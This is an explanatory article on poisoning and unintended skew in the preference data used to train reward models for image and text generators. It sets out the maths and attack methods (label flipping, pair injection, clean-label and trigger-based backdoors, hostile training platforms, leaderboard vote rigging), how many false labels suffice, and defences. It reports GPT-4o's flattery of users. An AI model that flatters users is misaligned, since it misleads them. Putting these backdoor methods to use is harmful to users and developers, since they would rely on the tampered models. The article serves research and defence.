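# Data poisoning and bias injection in the preference data used to train reward models

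## What are preference data, and what does it mean to poison them?

Preference data record which of two outputs, produced by a generator for the same prompt, a person or an AI model standing in for one judged better. Developers of image, video and text generators collect these choices in very large numbers, partly because relative judgements are often easier to gather than expert demonstrations of a good output, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues note in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). They use the choices to train a reward model, a network that scores individual outputs, and then tune the generator to earn higher scores. Anyone who can influence the choices can therefore indirectly influence the generator. Poisoning is deliberately tampering with training data to change what a model learns. Skew is unintentional bias in the data.

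### From clicks to scores

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two outputs, and a label marking which output a person chose. For example, a website might show a visitor two images for the prompt "a photo of a doctor", one of a man in a white coat and one of a woman in a white coat, and record that the visitor clicked on the man. The record doesn't include the reason for the choice. The visitor may have liked the lighting, noticed a badly drawn hand in the other picture, believed that doctors are men, or been paid to click on images of men.

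To turn many such clicks into scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every output has a hidden score r, and that the chance of one output beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

That difference, for two outputs to the same prompt, is the reward gap. A gap of zero means an even chance, and a gap of 2 means that A wins about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the network's scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair the loss is

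−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

which is large when the rejected output scores higher and shrinks towards zero as the chosen one pulls ahead. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing, so only the gaps carry meaning.

Suppose the dataset holds 100 pairs of doctor images, each with one man and one woman, equally well drawn, and people clicked on the man in 80 of them. The total loss is −80 log σ(g) − 20 log σ(−g), where g is the reward gap in favour of the man. It is smallest where σ(g) = 0.80, which gives g = ln(80/20) = 1.39. If the 100 pairs had instead compared a clean image with one that had botched hands, and people had clicked on the clean one 80 times, the fitted gap would also be 1.39. You can't tell from the gap alone whether it reflects a preference for male doctors or a judgement of quality. If the two effects add, a well-drawn woman and a man with botched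 hands get the same score.

Real reward models share their parameters across all prompts, so training on the doctor pairs also changes the scores for surgeons and nurses. The fitted gap therefore rarely equals the log-odds exactly, but the arithmetic still shows what the loss rewards.

### From scores to pictures

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model in place of the human judge. The generator produces an output y for a prompt x, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, because the scores are only reliable for outputs like those in the preference data, and because without the penalty the generator can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Rafailov and colleagues write the quantity to maximise, on average, as

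r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model produces y, π(y|x) is the same probability for the tuned model, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The ideal tuned generator produces each output with probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). In the doctors example, if the starting model draws men and women equally often and every man scores 1.39 above every woman, then with β = 1 the tuned generator draws four men for each woman, the same ratio as in the clicks. With β = 0.5 it draws sixteen. A light penalty can therefore make nearly all outputs match the majority's preference, even when no one has tampered with the data.

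Direct preference optimisation (DPO) tunes the generator on the same pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the ideal generator to express the reward in terms of the generator, as β · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) plus a term that is equal for all outputs to a prompt and cancels out of every gap. Substituting this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss gives a loss that can train the generator directly. Each training step makes the chosen output more likely relative to the rejected one, with the most weight on pairs that the generator currently ranks in the opposite order to the label. For diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise in stages, *Diffusion-DPO* adjusts the denoising at each stage, as *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) explains. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) lists exploitable flaws in the reward model among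 the drawbacks of RLHF. DPO removes that model but keeps the pairs, and at its optimum the 80 clicks still produce a gap of 1.39 in the reward implied by the generator.

Both routes are common for images. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, surveyed 14 text-to-image models released since mid-2023. They found no explicit report of RLHF (in which they include DPO) before May 2025, but every model with a public technical report from August 2025 onwards used it.

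### The image reward models and their data

Studies of bias in image generation often examine the reward models PickScore, ImageReward and the Human Preference Score (HPS) series. Each is built on an encoder, a pretrained network that turns an image or text into the features the reward model scores. The encoder is usually CLIP, which was trained on web data to match images with their captions. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers use these reward models to tune generators, filter images, pick the best of several candidates and rank competing systems. Its audit found demographic biases in the scores.

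PickScore was trained on choices that Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues collected through a web app for *Pick-a-Pic* (2023). Visitors typed any prompt, saw two images, and clicked the one they preferred or declared a tie. The app then replaced the losing image and kept the winner on screen, so one image could win several pairs in a row. Visitors logged in with a Gmail or Discord account, and the team banned people who clicked implausibly fast or ran several copies of the app at once. The published dataset identifies users only by anonymised numbers. Kirstain and colleagues acknowledge that some users may have judged carelessly and that users' biases may have entered the data. On held-out prompts, PickScore predicted users' choices 70.5% of the time, compared with 68.0% for human experts, who were friends and colleagues of the team. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) trains image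 generators on the data, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits separate rewards to the 631 users with the most pairs.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) hired annotators through a professional labelling company to build ImageRewardDB, the preference dataset for *ImageReward*. The prompts came from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts people had typed into Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. Annotators rated each image for alignment (does it match the prompt?), fidelity (is it well formed and true to its subject?) and harmlessness, then ranked the four to nine images for each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine images without ties yields 36 preference pairs, so one person's ranking for a single prompt can produce many rows of the dataset.

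The first HPS is based on choices people made while using an image generator, rather than on survey answers. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, downloaded the chat history of a Discord channel where a bot turned prompts into images. When a user sent one image back to the bot for refinement, they counted that image as preferred and the others from the same prompt as rejected.

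Its successor, HPDv2, replaced the Discord users with contractors and was used to train HPSv2. In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) worried that prompts were skewed, because 15.0% of DiffusionDB prompts name the illustrator Greg Rutkowski and 28.5% include "artstation", the name of an art website. They had ChatGPT remove such style words and rewrite each prompt as one plain sentence. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, extended HPDv2 with images from newer generators, real photographs and choices by users of the image service Midjourney. Outside the Midjourney portion, 9 to 19 annotators judged each pair.

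| Reward model | Encoder | Who chose | Source of the prompts | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | CLIP | 2,659 Discord users | the same users | 25,205 |
| PickScore | CLIP | 4,375 web-app users | the same users | 583,747 |
| ImageReward | BLIP | hired annotators | DiffusionDB | 136,892 pairs from rankings |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 57 contractors | DiffusionDB via ChatGPT; photo captions | 798,090 |
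| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL | hired annotators; Midjourney users | HPDv2; photo captions; Midjourney users | 1.17 million |

### What there is to tamper with

The most obvious attack is label flipping, which reverses which output of an existing pair counts as chosen. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) models an attacker who can change labels but not the size of the dataset. Pair injection adds new preference pairs, and *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) treats it as a separate kind of attack. The difference matters because it affects how many pairs the attacker must flip or add. In the doctor example, an attacker who starts from a 50-to-50 split can produce the 80-to-20 split and its gap of 1.39 by flipping 30 labels. An attacker who can only add pairs needs 150 of them, all favouring the man, to reach the same odds.

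To flip labels, an attacker needs access to existing records or to the people who make them, but adding pairs may require only an account. The attacker can also tie the preference to a trigger, a word or phrase in the prompt that sets off the trained behaviour, and leave the scores for all other prompts roughly unchanged.

An attacker can also poison preference data through the images being compared. Duan and colleagues describe a contributor who submits images and prompts for annotation but does not control the labels. If that contributor crafts the images so that honest annotators will choose the intended one, the attack is clean-label poisoning, and a check for false labels will not detect it. The choice of images also matters when no one is attacking, because a team that compares only one generator's outputs will learn nothing about attributes that generator never draws.

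Prompts are another possible source of bias. Wu and colleagues found that 34.9% of the examples in Pick-a-Pic use a prompt that recurs more than 50 times, although such prompts make up only 4.7% of the distinct ones. Kirstain and colleagues offset this by giving frequent prompts less weight in training. Rewriting prompts can also change their meaning. One of the sample prompts that ChatGPT cleaned for HPDv2 was for a Star Wars portrait of Robert Redford. The cleaned version keeps the Star Wars character but drops Redford, even though his name is not a style word. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the cleaning may introduce bias, though they had found no such pattern.

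The least conspicuous way to bias preference data is through the annotators' instructions. The guide for HPDv2 tells annotators to rank a more attractive image above a badly distorted one even if the distorted one fits the prompt better. In its example, the cat should have two horns, but a tidy cat with elf ears ranks above a misshapen one with horns. Xu and colleagues likewise put fidelity and harmlessness above alignment with the prompt in most cases, and their guide gives a person eating noodles with their hands as an example of low fidelity. An annotator who follows that guide rates an image lower because of how someone in it eats, and the reward model is trained on that rating as a measure of image quality. A single sentence in such a guide can change thousands of labels given in good faith.

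### Poisoning and skew

Intent separates poisoning from skew. A special publication from NIST, the US standards agency, divides bias in AI into systemic, statistical and human kinds. Statistical bias comes from unrepresentative samples and, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, can arise without prejudice or discriminatory intent. A preference dataset built from one Discord channel roughly fits that description, because its users were choosing pictures for themselves and were not asked to represent anyone else.

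The Bradley–Terry loss uses only the prompt, the chosen output and the rejected output, so it doesn't account for why an annotator made a choice. If thirty bribed clicks favor the same outputs as thirty sincere ones on the same pairs, they produce the same gradients, and therefore the same reward model and the same pictures.

People who inspect the data are only somewhat better placed. In image classification, a checker can see that a cat labelled as a dog is wrong, but preferences have no such standard. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* that even manual screening cannot reliably pick out planted labels, since each may just express an unusual taste. In their most extreme case, poisoning 0.3% of the training data was enough for the attack to succeed completely. Any evidence of intent lies in patterns across many labels, such as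 one account always favouring the same brand, or a preference appearing only when a certain word does. To look for the first pattern, a developer has to know who gave each label. Pick-a-Pic keeps that link in anonymised form, but the HPDv2 team did not record who made each choice, according to the dataset's datasheet.

Collecting several opinions on each pair helps against a lone saboteur, because the other annotators outvote them, but it helps much less against a taste that most annotators share. Of the pairs judged by hired annotators, Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3 only on those where confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. Such a filter discards minority tastes along with sabotage, and it keeps widely held prejudices as if they were reliable data.

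The distinction between skew and poisoning still affects how a developer should respond. Skew does not change while a developer measures it, and a broader sample of annotators or prompts may reduce it. A poisoner picks the labels that do the most damage for the least effort, and can change tactics once a defence becomes known.

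## Who can tamper with preference data, and has anyone done so?

Several groups handle preference data before a reward model trains on it, and each controls different parts of it. A paid annotator sets only the labels on the pairs they receive, while someone who publishes a dataset writes the prompts, picks the outputs and sets every label.

| Who | Prompts | Outputs compared | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
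| Paid annotator | no | no | their own |
| User of a voting site | their own | no | their own |
| Chat user who clicks thumbs-up | their own | no | their own ratings |
| Uploader of an open dataset | all | all | all |
| Operator of a training platform | all | all | all |
| Operator of an AI judge | no | no | all that the judge gives |

### Annotators, uploaders and AI judges

Annotation companies check their workers. Duan and colleagues describe platforms that mix in questions with known answers and keep a trust score for each worker. These checks catch people who click at random, but they are much less effective against an annotator who answers honestly except on pairs that show a certain politician or brand, because few of the test questions will cover that subject.

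It is less clear whether an attacker can get inside such a workflow. BadReward, a clean-label attack by Duan and colleagues, requires some access, and they call access to the workforce "a stated premise of our threat model, not a verifiable fact".

Their survey of 14 text-to-image models supports a different part of the case, that developers now use preference data at all. It found RLHF in every public technical report since August 2025, but only five models had such a report, all from Chinese companies (two from Alibaba and one each from ByteDance, Tencent and Meituan). RLHF use was unclear for four others: Imagen 4 and Gemini 3 Pro Image from Google, Flux.2 from Black Forest Labs, and GPT Image 1.5 from OpenAI. RLHF therefore looks standard among developers who publish their methods, but the survey doesn't show whether the others use it. It also doesn't identify who labelled each company's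 preference pairs, which an attacker would need to know.

An attacker who uploads poisoned preference data doesn't need access to the workforce that labels data for the developer. Duan and colleagues assume a developer who gathers preference data from public internet sources. In one version of their attack, the attacker writes the prompt, supplies both images and sets the label. The attacker still has to persuade a developer to use the data.

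Some developers replace annotators with an AI judge, often a vision-language model, which processes both images and text. Whoever chooses that model or writes its instructions can shift every label at once, and the judge can also pass on unintended traits of its own. Duan and colleagues did not test whether their crafted images would mislead an AI judge.

### A training platform that flips labels

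Many developers tune models with ready-made RLHF software. TRL, an open-source library, had more than 8 million downloads by early 2025, according to *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025). Entezami and Naseh tested what would happen if such a platform's operator were hostile.

The platform contains a hidden classifier, a small network that detects a topic the attacker cares about. When a user submits preference pairs, the classifier identifies the ones on that topic, and the platform flips the labels on some or all of them before training the reward model. It doesn't change other pairs, so a user with an unrelated task gets a normal result. The user's original copy of the data is also unchanged, so rereading it would not reveal the flipped labels.

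In the experiment, the user wanted a chatbot to produce less hate speech. Entezami and Naseh took 6,192 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of choices between chatbot answers, and their classifier flagged 25% of them as containing hate speech. Flipping a quarter of the flagged pairs meant changing about 390, or roughly 6% of all the pairs.

A clean reward model built on DistilBERT, a small language model, agreed with the human label on 65.7% of test pairs. Agreement fell to 63.7% when a quarter of the flagged pairs were flipped, and to 59.1% when all of them were. For a reward model built on GPT-2, it fell from 66.7% to 65.6% and 63.4% under the same conditions. A developer with no clean model for comparison would struggle to notice a drop of one or two points. Yet the poisoned reward models generally gave higher scores than the clean ones to a separate set of 1,284 texts chosen for their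 relevance to hate speech.

Entezami and Naseh then tuned three sizes of GPT-2 with these reward models and scored the outputs with the clean one. Even the lightest poisoning shifted the scores, mostly downwards, though the pattern varied between generators. Whoever controls the training code can change any label, but this experiment is thin evidence of how much harm such a platform could do. The largest generator had 762 million parameters, no people judged the outputs, and the clean reward model disagreed with human labels about a third of the time.

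### Voters on public leaderboards

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is a website where visitors type a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes, scoring each language model rather than each output. Arena's *FAQ* invites visitors to submit as many votes as they like. According to Arena's policy page *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, the site releases some of the votes in research datasets and gives companies the conversations from tests of their unreleased models to help improve those models. Anyone who trains on the released votes would also train on any rigged votes among them.

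To rig a vote, an attacker has to work out which model wrote which answer. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), simple classifiers based on the words in an answer identified most target models with more than 95% accuracy. In a simulation, an attacker who voted only when the target appeared needed 1,880 votes to lift GPT-4o mini from fourth place to first, but had to submit about 120,000 prompts for the model to appear often enough.

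*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient attack than voting only when the target model appears. The site has more than 190 models, so any one of them appears in only about 1% of comparisons. But the Bradley–Terry fit estimates all the scores jointly, so a vote against a rival can help the target even in a comparison that doesn't include it. In a simulation that started from 1.7 million past votes, an attacker who voted in every comparison needed only hundreds of new votes to raise a model's rank.

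In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tried a simple rule on about 100,000 public votes covering 55 models. The attacker votes for the target model if it appears, and otherwise for the weaker model. This raised some models by up to 15 places. Gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes.

Fleisig and colleagues also raised rankings without casting a false vote. If a model is unusually good in one language, an attacker can keep prompting in that language and vote sincerely, so a check for dishonest votes will find nothing. They point out that reusing those prompts to test new models will favour models similar to the target. Combining this tactic with rigged votes and extra copies of well-chosen competitors moved models by up to 45 places.

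### What has happened outside the laboratory

The researchers ran all of these attacks on archived votes or on models they had trained themselves. Real incidents are harder to interpret, mostly because intent is hard to establish.

Leaderboard rigging is unproven. Chatbot Arena stated in a note in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that it was "not aware of any attempts" to manipulate its ranking. This is weak reassurance because a competent attacker would go unnoticed, but the site already had rate limits and bot detection and was adding logins and CAPTCHAs.

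Gamblers with no connection to an AI company could also profit from rigging votes. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, a blog post from a company that sells bot detection, describes a bet on Polymarket, a prediction market, about which company will have the best AI model. The bet pays out according to Arena's text ranking at noon on December 31, 2026. One anonymous forum user has claimed to have won thousands of dollars by rigging votes and betting on the result, and the leaderboard's operators replied that such an attack would fail. A gambler's votes need to avoid removal only until the payout, whereas votes meant to poison a reward model have to stay in the data until someone trains on them.

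A separate dispute concerns the companies whose models compete on LMArena. Singh and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that private testing before release and uneven access to data favoured some providers. LMArena rejected parts of the criticism in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* and defended the platform's integrity. LMArena openly allows providers to test several variants of a model before release, so the dispute is more about whether the rules are fair than about tampering.

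Abdel Magid and colleagues report that an earlier study, *Concept2Concept*, found child sexual abuse material in the Pick-a-Pic dataset. This looks like carelessness rather than deliberate poisoning. The web app let visitors type any prompt, so such images could enter without anyone trying to influence a reward model. Better screening should have caught them, whatever the users intended.

Preference data can be skewed without coordinated tampering, as happened with GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company traced part of the problem to a new reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. Enough users sincerely liked being agreed with to skew the feedback.

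A hostile user could exploit the same channel. Entezami and Naseh describe a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues in which the attackers are chat users with no special access. They put trigger words in their prompts to influence the preference data that the company collects from its chats, and thereby the reward model trained on that data.

### Annotators who want the model to share their views

An annotator can also misreport their preferences without meaning any harm. Someone who thinks a chatbot should be more patriotic or more cautious may get closer to that result by exaggerating than by answering honestly.

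Fleisig and colleagues trace the problem to a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues, who showed that fitting the Bradley–Terry model to many people's choices amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below it. Suppose five annotators each compare all three pairs among pictures A, B and C. Three prefer B, then A, then C, and the other two prefer A, then B, then C. B wins eight comparisons, A wins seven and C wins none, so B gets the highest score. If the two annotators who prefer A falsely mark C as better than B, B drops to six wins. A then has the highest score with seven, even though neither false label involves A and a majority still prefers B to A.

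Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked whether any training method can remove the incentive to misreport preferences. In their model, each of k annotators values outputs by a weighted sum of known features and labels a fixed set of output pairs. Because a label records only which output won, an annotator exaggerates by choosing more consistently than their real preferences warrant. A method is strategyproof if no annotator can expect a result they prefer from labelling with false weights, whatever the others do.

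Pessimistic Social Welfare and MaxMin-RLHF, two existing methods for learning from people who disagree, are provably not strategyproof, meaning that an annotator can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Under Pessimistic Social Welfare, a single annotator can in the worst case leave the group with an almost worthless generator by feigning a strong preference about a feature that nobody, including the annotator, cares about.

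Preventing this can greatly reduce annotators' average satisfaction with the result. Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, where k is the number of annotators. With ten annotators, that is a tenth at most, and collecting more labels doesn't help. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which says that a rule no voter can manipulate must either always obey one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. The first kind of rule does badly when all the other annotators want the opposite, and the second does badly when nobody wants either option. Annotators who agree about most things would lose far less.

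The problem is easier under the stronger assumption that the generator can adjust each feature independently of the others. A developer can then estimate every annotator's weights separately and take the median for each feature. If five annotators give smiling faces weights of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the last one pretends the weight is 40, the mean jumps from 2 to 9.2 while the median stays at 2. Kleine Buening and colleagues combine the median with a cautious allowance for estimation error. An annotator can still gain a little by lying under their method, but under suitable conditions on the data, the possible gain shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels per annotator.

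Their bound on the generator's remaining shortfall includes a term that grows with the number of annotators. If that number doubles, each annotator must supply four times as many labels to keep the term the same size. The number of labels per annotator varies widely across existing datasets. HPDv2's 57 contractors averaged about 14,000 choices each, while Pick-a-Pic's users averaged 133. The developer must also know who made each choice.

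## How many false labels does it take to change a reward model?

Flipping 0.3% of the labels was enough to change the reward model in some experiments, while poisoning 10% of the pairs mostly failed in others. The poisoned share of the whole dataset is a poor guide to the danger because a reward model learns about a topic mainly from the pairs on that topic.

### A narrow topic in a large dataset

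Suppose a preference dataset holds 45,000 pairs, including 900 that an attacker added to favour one brand of car over another. Only 100 honestly labelled pairs compare the two brands, and they split evenly, so without the attack the reward gap between the brands would be zero. The attacker's pairs make up 2% of the dataset but 90% of the pairs about the two brands. They shift the split to 950 to 50, and the fitted reward gap becomes ln(950/50) = ln 19 ≈ 2.94. With β = 1, a generator that used to draw both brands equally often would draw the favoured one 19 times out of 20.

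Starting from n evenly split pairs, an attacker who wants a gap of g needs

n(e^g − 1)/2 added pairs, or n(σ(g) − 1/2) flipped labels.

Neither formula depends on the size of the rest of the dataset. For a gap of 2.94, the attacker needs 900 additions or 45 flips, and the flips would change about 0.1% of the dataset. To produce the same gap for a feature that varies in every pair, such as brightness, the attacker would need 20,250 flips if people were evenly split on it.

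Later additions also have less effect. The first 100 raise the gap from zero to 1.10, while the last 100 raise it by 0.11.

To concentrate false labels like this, an attacker needs some control over which pairs they label. If each pair went to one of HPDv2's 57 contractors at random, a dishonest contractor would see about two of the 100 brand pairs and could not flip 45. Pick-a-Pic's visitors had some control because they wrote their own prompts, and 900 choices is about as many as seven average users made. The real effect would probably be smaller than 2.94, since honest pairs about other cars would also affect the same scores.

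### What one flip does to training

The gradient of the loss determines how strongly each labelled pair changes the reward model's parameters, and in which direction. Let h be the current reward of output A minus that of output B. A label favouring A pushes this gap up with strength σ(−h), and a label favouring B pushes it down with strength σ(h). Flipping the label from A to B therefore changes the pair's push on the gap by σ(−h) + σ(h), which equals 1 for every value of h.

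The loss −log σ(h) has gradient −σ(−h)∇h, and the loss for the reversed label has gradient σ(h)∇h, so reversing a label changes the gradient by exactly ∇h. If the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of an output's features ψ, then ∇h is ψ(A) − ψ(B), a fixed vector that the attacker can compute before training begins.

The identity explains why the attacker needs far fewer flips than additions in the car example. At a gap of 2.94, the 50 honest pairs that favour the second brand each pull the gap down with strength 0.95, and the 50 that favour the first brand each push it up with strength 0.05. The net downward pull is 45. Each flip offsets 1 unit of that pull at any gap, so the attacker needs 45 flips. An added pair offsets only 0.05 at this gap, because the model already predicts its label with probability 0.95, so the attacker needs 900 additions.

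Yang, Xu and Lai prove the identity for DPO in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, where the shift is β times the feature difference. Their proof covers log-linear generators, whose log-probabilities are linear in the features apart from a normalising term. They extend it to reward models, but the shift stays constant only if the reward is linear, as it is for a linear scorer on top of a frozen encoder. If the encoder is also trained, the size and direction of the shift change during training.

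### Finding the fewest flips

Because each flip causes a fixed shift, an attacker can plan by adding the shifts together. The attacker picks a target model, calculates how strongly the honest data would pull training away from it, and looks for the smallest set of pairs whose flips cancel that pull. Yang and colleagues show that if the flips cancel it exactly, training on the altered labels ends at the target. If a remainder of length ε is left, the trained parameters end within ε/m of the target, where m measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum.

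No known algorithm efficiently finds the best set of labels to flip in every case, because even deciding whether a suitable set exists is NP-hard. Yang and colleagues offer two approximate methods. The slower one adapts methods for finding short vectors in lattices. The faster one picks flips one at a time, choosing each to align with the change still needed.

Their certificates are more useful to a defender, because they rule out small attacks whatever method the attacker uses. Let G be the length of the pull that the flips must cancel, and B the length of the largest shift that any single flip produces. The attacker needs at least G/B flips, and reaches that minimum only if all the shifts point the same way. Let μ be the largest overlap in direction between any two shifts, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for parallel. No set of K flips can cancel the pull exactly if

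G² > B²(K + μK(K − 1)).

With G = 10 and B = 1, the certificate rules out every attack with fewer than 100 flips if μ is 0, but only those with fewer than 10 if μ is 1. Two nearly identical comparisons anywhere in the dataset push μ close to 1, so the guarantee is likely to be weak for large datasets with repeated prompts. A dataset that fails the test may still be safe, since the certificate gives no evidence that a successful attack exists.

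Yang and colleagues tested both algorithms on Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset of choices between text responses. They picked some labels at random, calculated the target model that flipping them would produce, and checked whether the algorithms could find the flips. On 50 pairs with seven flips, both algorithms found all seven, and the retrained model was about 19 times as far from the clean model as from the target. On 401 pairs with ten flips, the faster algorithm did better on dissimilar pairs than on randomly drawn ones.

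These tests check the mathematics more than how hard a real attack would be. Seven flips out of 50 is 14% of the data, and every target was reachable because the team had created it by flipping labels.

### Experiments in which little poison was enough

The 0.3% figure comes from *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, where Wu and colleagues flipped labels to promote or demote chosen outputs. An attack succeeds if a promoted output scores higher than other outputs, or a demoted one scores lower. They compared two ways of choosing which labels to flip. The gradient-based method estimates how each label affects the target's score through training, then flips the most influential ones. The distance-based method flips pairs that contain an output similar to the target, measuring similarity by the raw input, learned features or the clean reward model's scores.

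They tried both on four kinds of data:

- answers to questions, labelled by which one was less harmful, with a reward model built on the language model LLaMA-7B
- simulated robot movements in MuJoCo, a physics simulator
- Atari games, with screen images as input
- Amazon ratings of home and kitchen products, converted into pairs

In many cases the best attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time with 1% to 10% of the labels flipped. For the harmlessness labels, flipping 0.3% was enough, or about 90 of 30,000 pairs. The simpler distance-based attack often matched the gradient-based one and sometimes clearly beat it, though neither was best everywhere. So an attacker may not need heavy computation, or even a precise model of the training process.

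The lowest figure is also one of the least certain. Wu and colleagues ran most experiments five times with freshly collected data, but ran the language-model one only once because of its cost. They also used a loose standard for stealth, counting an attack as stealthy if the reward model's accuracy on test pairs did not fall much. They argued that a drop of more than ten percentage points need not arouse suspicion, because people disagree about preferences. A developer who tracks accuracy closely might be harder to fool.

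An attacker can only tune the flips against a sample of competing outputs, but Wu and colleagues also proved that, with a large enough sample, the result approximates the best attack on the whole population of outputs. The guarantee is very loose. For a reward function with ten dimensions, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, their formula requires about 700,000 outputs. The experiments are better evidence that the attacks work on new outputs.

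Other work supports the finding that a small share can be enough. *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced RankPoison, which selects labels to flip so that the tuned model writes longer answers, which take more computing power to produce, while keeping its safety training intact. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 language models and found that larger models were not reliably safer. It also found a roughly log-linear relationship between the poison ratio and the effect, meaning that they form a nearly straight line when one of them is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

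In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found that, with a trigger in the prompts, poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to produce harmful behaviour under DPO. They put the figure for RLHF with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, at 4% or more.

### How many new pairs an attacker must add

Nika, Nöther and colleagues analyzed pair injection mathematically in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*. They assumed linear rewards, log-linear generators, and an attacker who knows everything about the training setup and can write a pair with any desired difference in features.

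For RLHF with n honest pairs, where the reward model scores each output as a whole, they show that the attacker can always reach the target with at most

(λW² + 2nW) / 0.28

added pairs, rounded up. Here W is the length of a vector of reward weights that makes the target generator optimal, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. The 0.28 is the most that a single added pair can contribute, and it is limited because an added pair pushes less as the model comes to agree with it. With W = 1 and a negligible λ, the formula gives about seven added pairs for every honest one.

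This result is an upper bound, so that many pairs are enough, but fewer might also work. Yang and colleagues nevertheless cite it as showing that an attacker needs a number of pairs proportional to the size of the original dataset. The car example shows why that can't be a general rule. There, 900 additions were enough because nearly all the honest pairs had nothing to do with the two brands.

For DPO, Nika and colleagues also prove a lower bound. If D is the distance between the target's parameters and the starting model's, and the attacker must hit the target almost exactly, the number of added pairs is at least

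λD² / 0.28 − n.

With λ = 1, D = 10 and 100 honest pairs, the attacker needs about 260 false labels. With 45,000 honest pairs, the bound is negative and therefore useless. It subtracts the number of honest pairs, n, as though every one of them might already help the attacker, so it is least informative for the large datasets that developers use.

Nika and colleagues combine the two bounds to compare the training methods. The farther the target lies from the starting model, the more injected pairs an attack on DPO needs relative to one on RLHF, which suggests that DPO stays closer to its starting point. Pathmanathan and colleagues found the opposite ranking in experiments. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because the theorem covers only linear models and injected pairs without a trigger. Its comparison also becomes uninformative when the honest dataset is large. The experiments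 are more relevant evidence for large language models.

### When the poison mostly failed

By contrast, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) found RLHF surprisingly robust to poisoned labels.

A more recent study shows where an attack can become less effective. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained two language models with DPO on choices between chatbot answers from HH-RLHF. They poisoned 10% of the pairs, with any prompt about AI as the trigger. In each poisoned pair, the chosen answer expressed an unrequested negative view of AI, and the rejected answer gave similar information without that view.

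On new prompts about AI, Pythia-2.8B gave negative answers 30% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B did so 7% of the time, both up from 1% before the training. Qwen's rate is far lower than one might expect from the poison ratio, but a model that volunteers a planted opinion in 7% of its answers on a topic could still reach many people. Both models' helpfulness scores rose after the poisoned training, Qwen's from 58.2% to 76.5%, so a developer would have had little reason to worry.

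The models had learned the false preference. Pythia assigned a higher probability to the chosen answer in 6.5% of the poisoned pairs before training and in 98.7% afterwards. For Qwen, the figure rose from 1.3% to 99.6%. The models had trained on these pairs, so memorisation may account for part of the rise.

The BenchDoor team suggests that the DPO loss may explain this, but did not test the idea. Because the loss only compares the two answers, training can lower it without making the chosen answer likely. Suppose the chosen answer starts with a probability of one in a million and the rejected one with ten in a million. If training raises the first to three in a million and cuts the second to one in a million, the chosen answer becomes three times as likely as the rejected one, but the generator will still almost never write it.

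Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model directly on the desired output, gave much higher figures in the same work. When the team trained the smaller Qwen2.5-3B to label the sentiment of tweets, 100 poisoned examples, or 1% of the training set, made it label non-negative texts about AI as negative at least 99% of the time. So prompts about AI can work as a trigger. But producing a one-word label is much easier than inserting an opinion into a full answer, and the model was different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of DPO. The team ran each setup only once.

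### Why the estimates disagree

| Study | Poison ratio | Attacker's goal | Learner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
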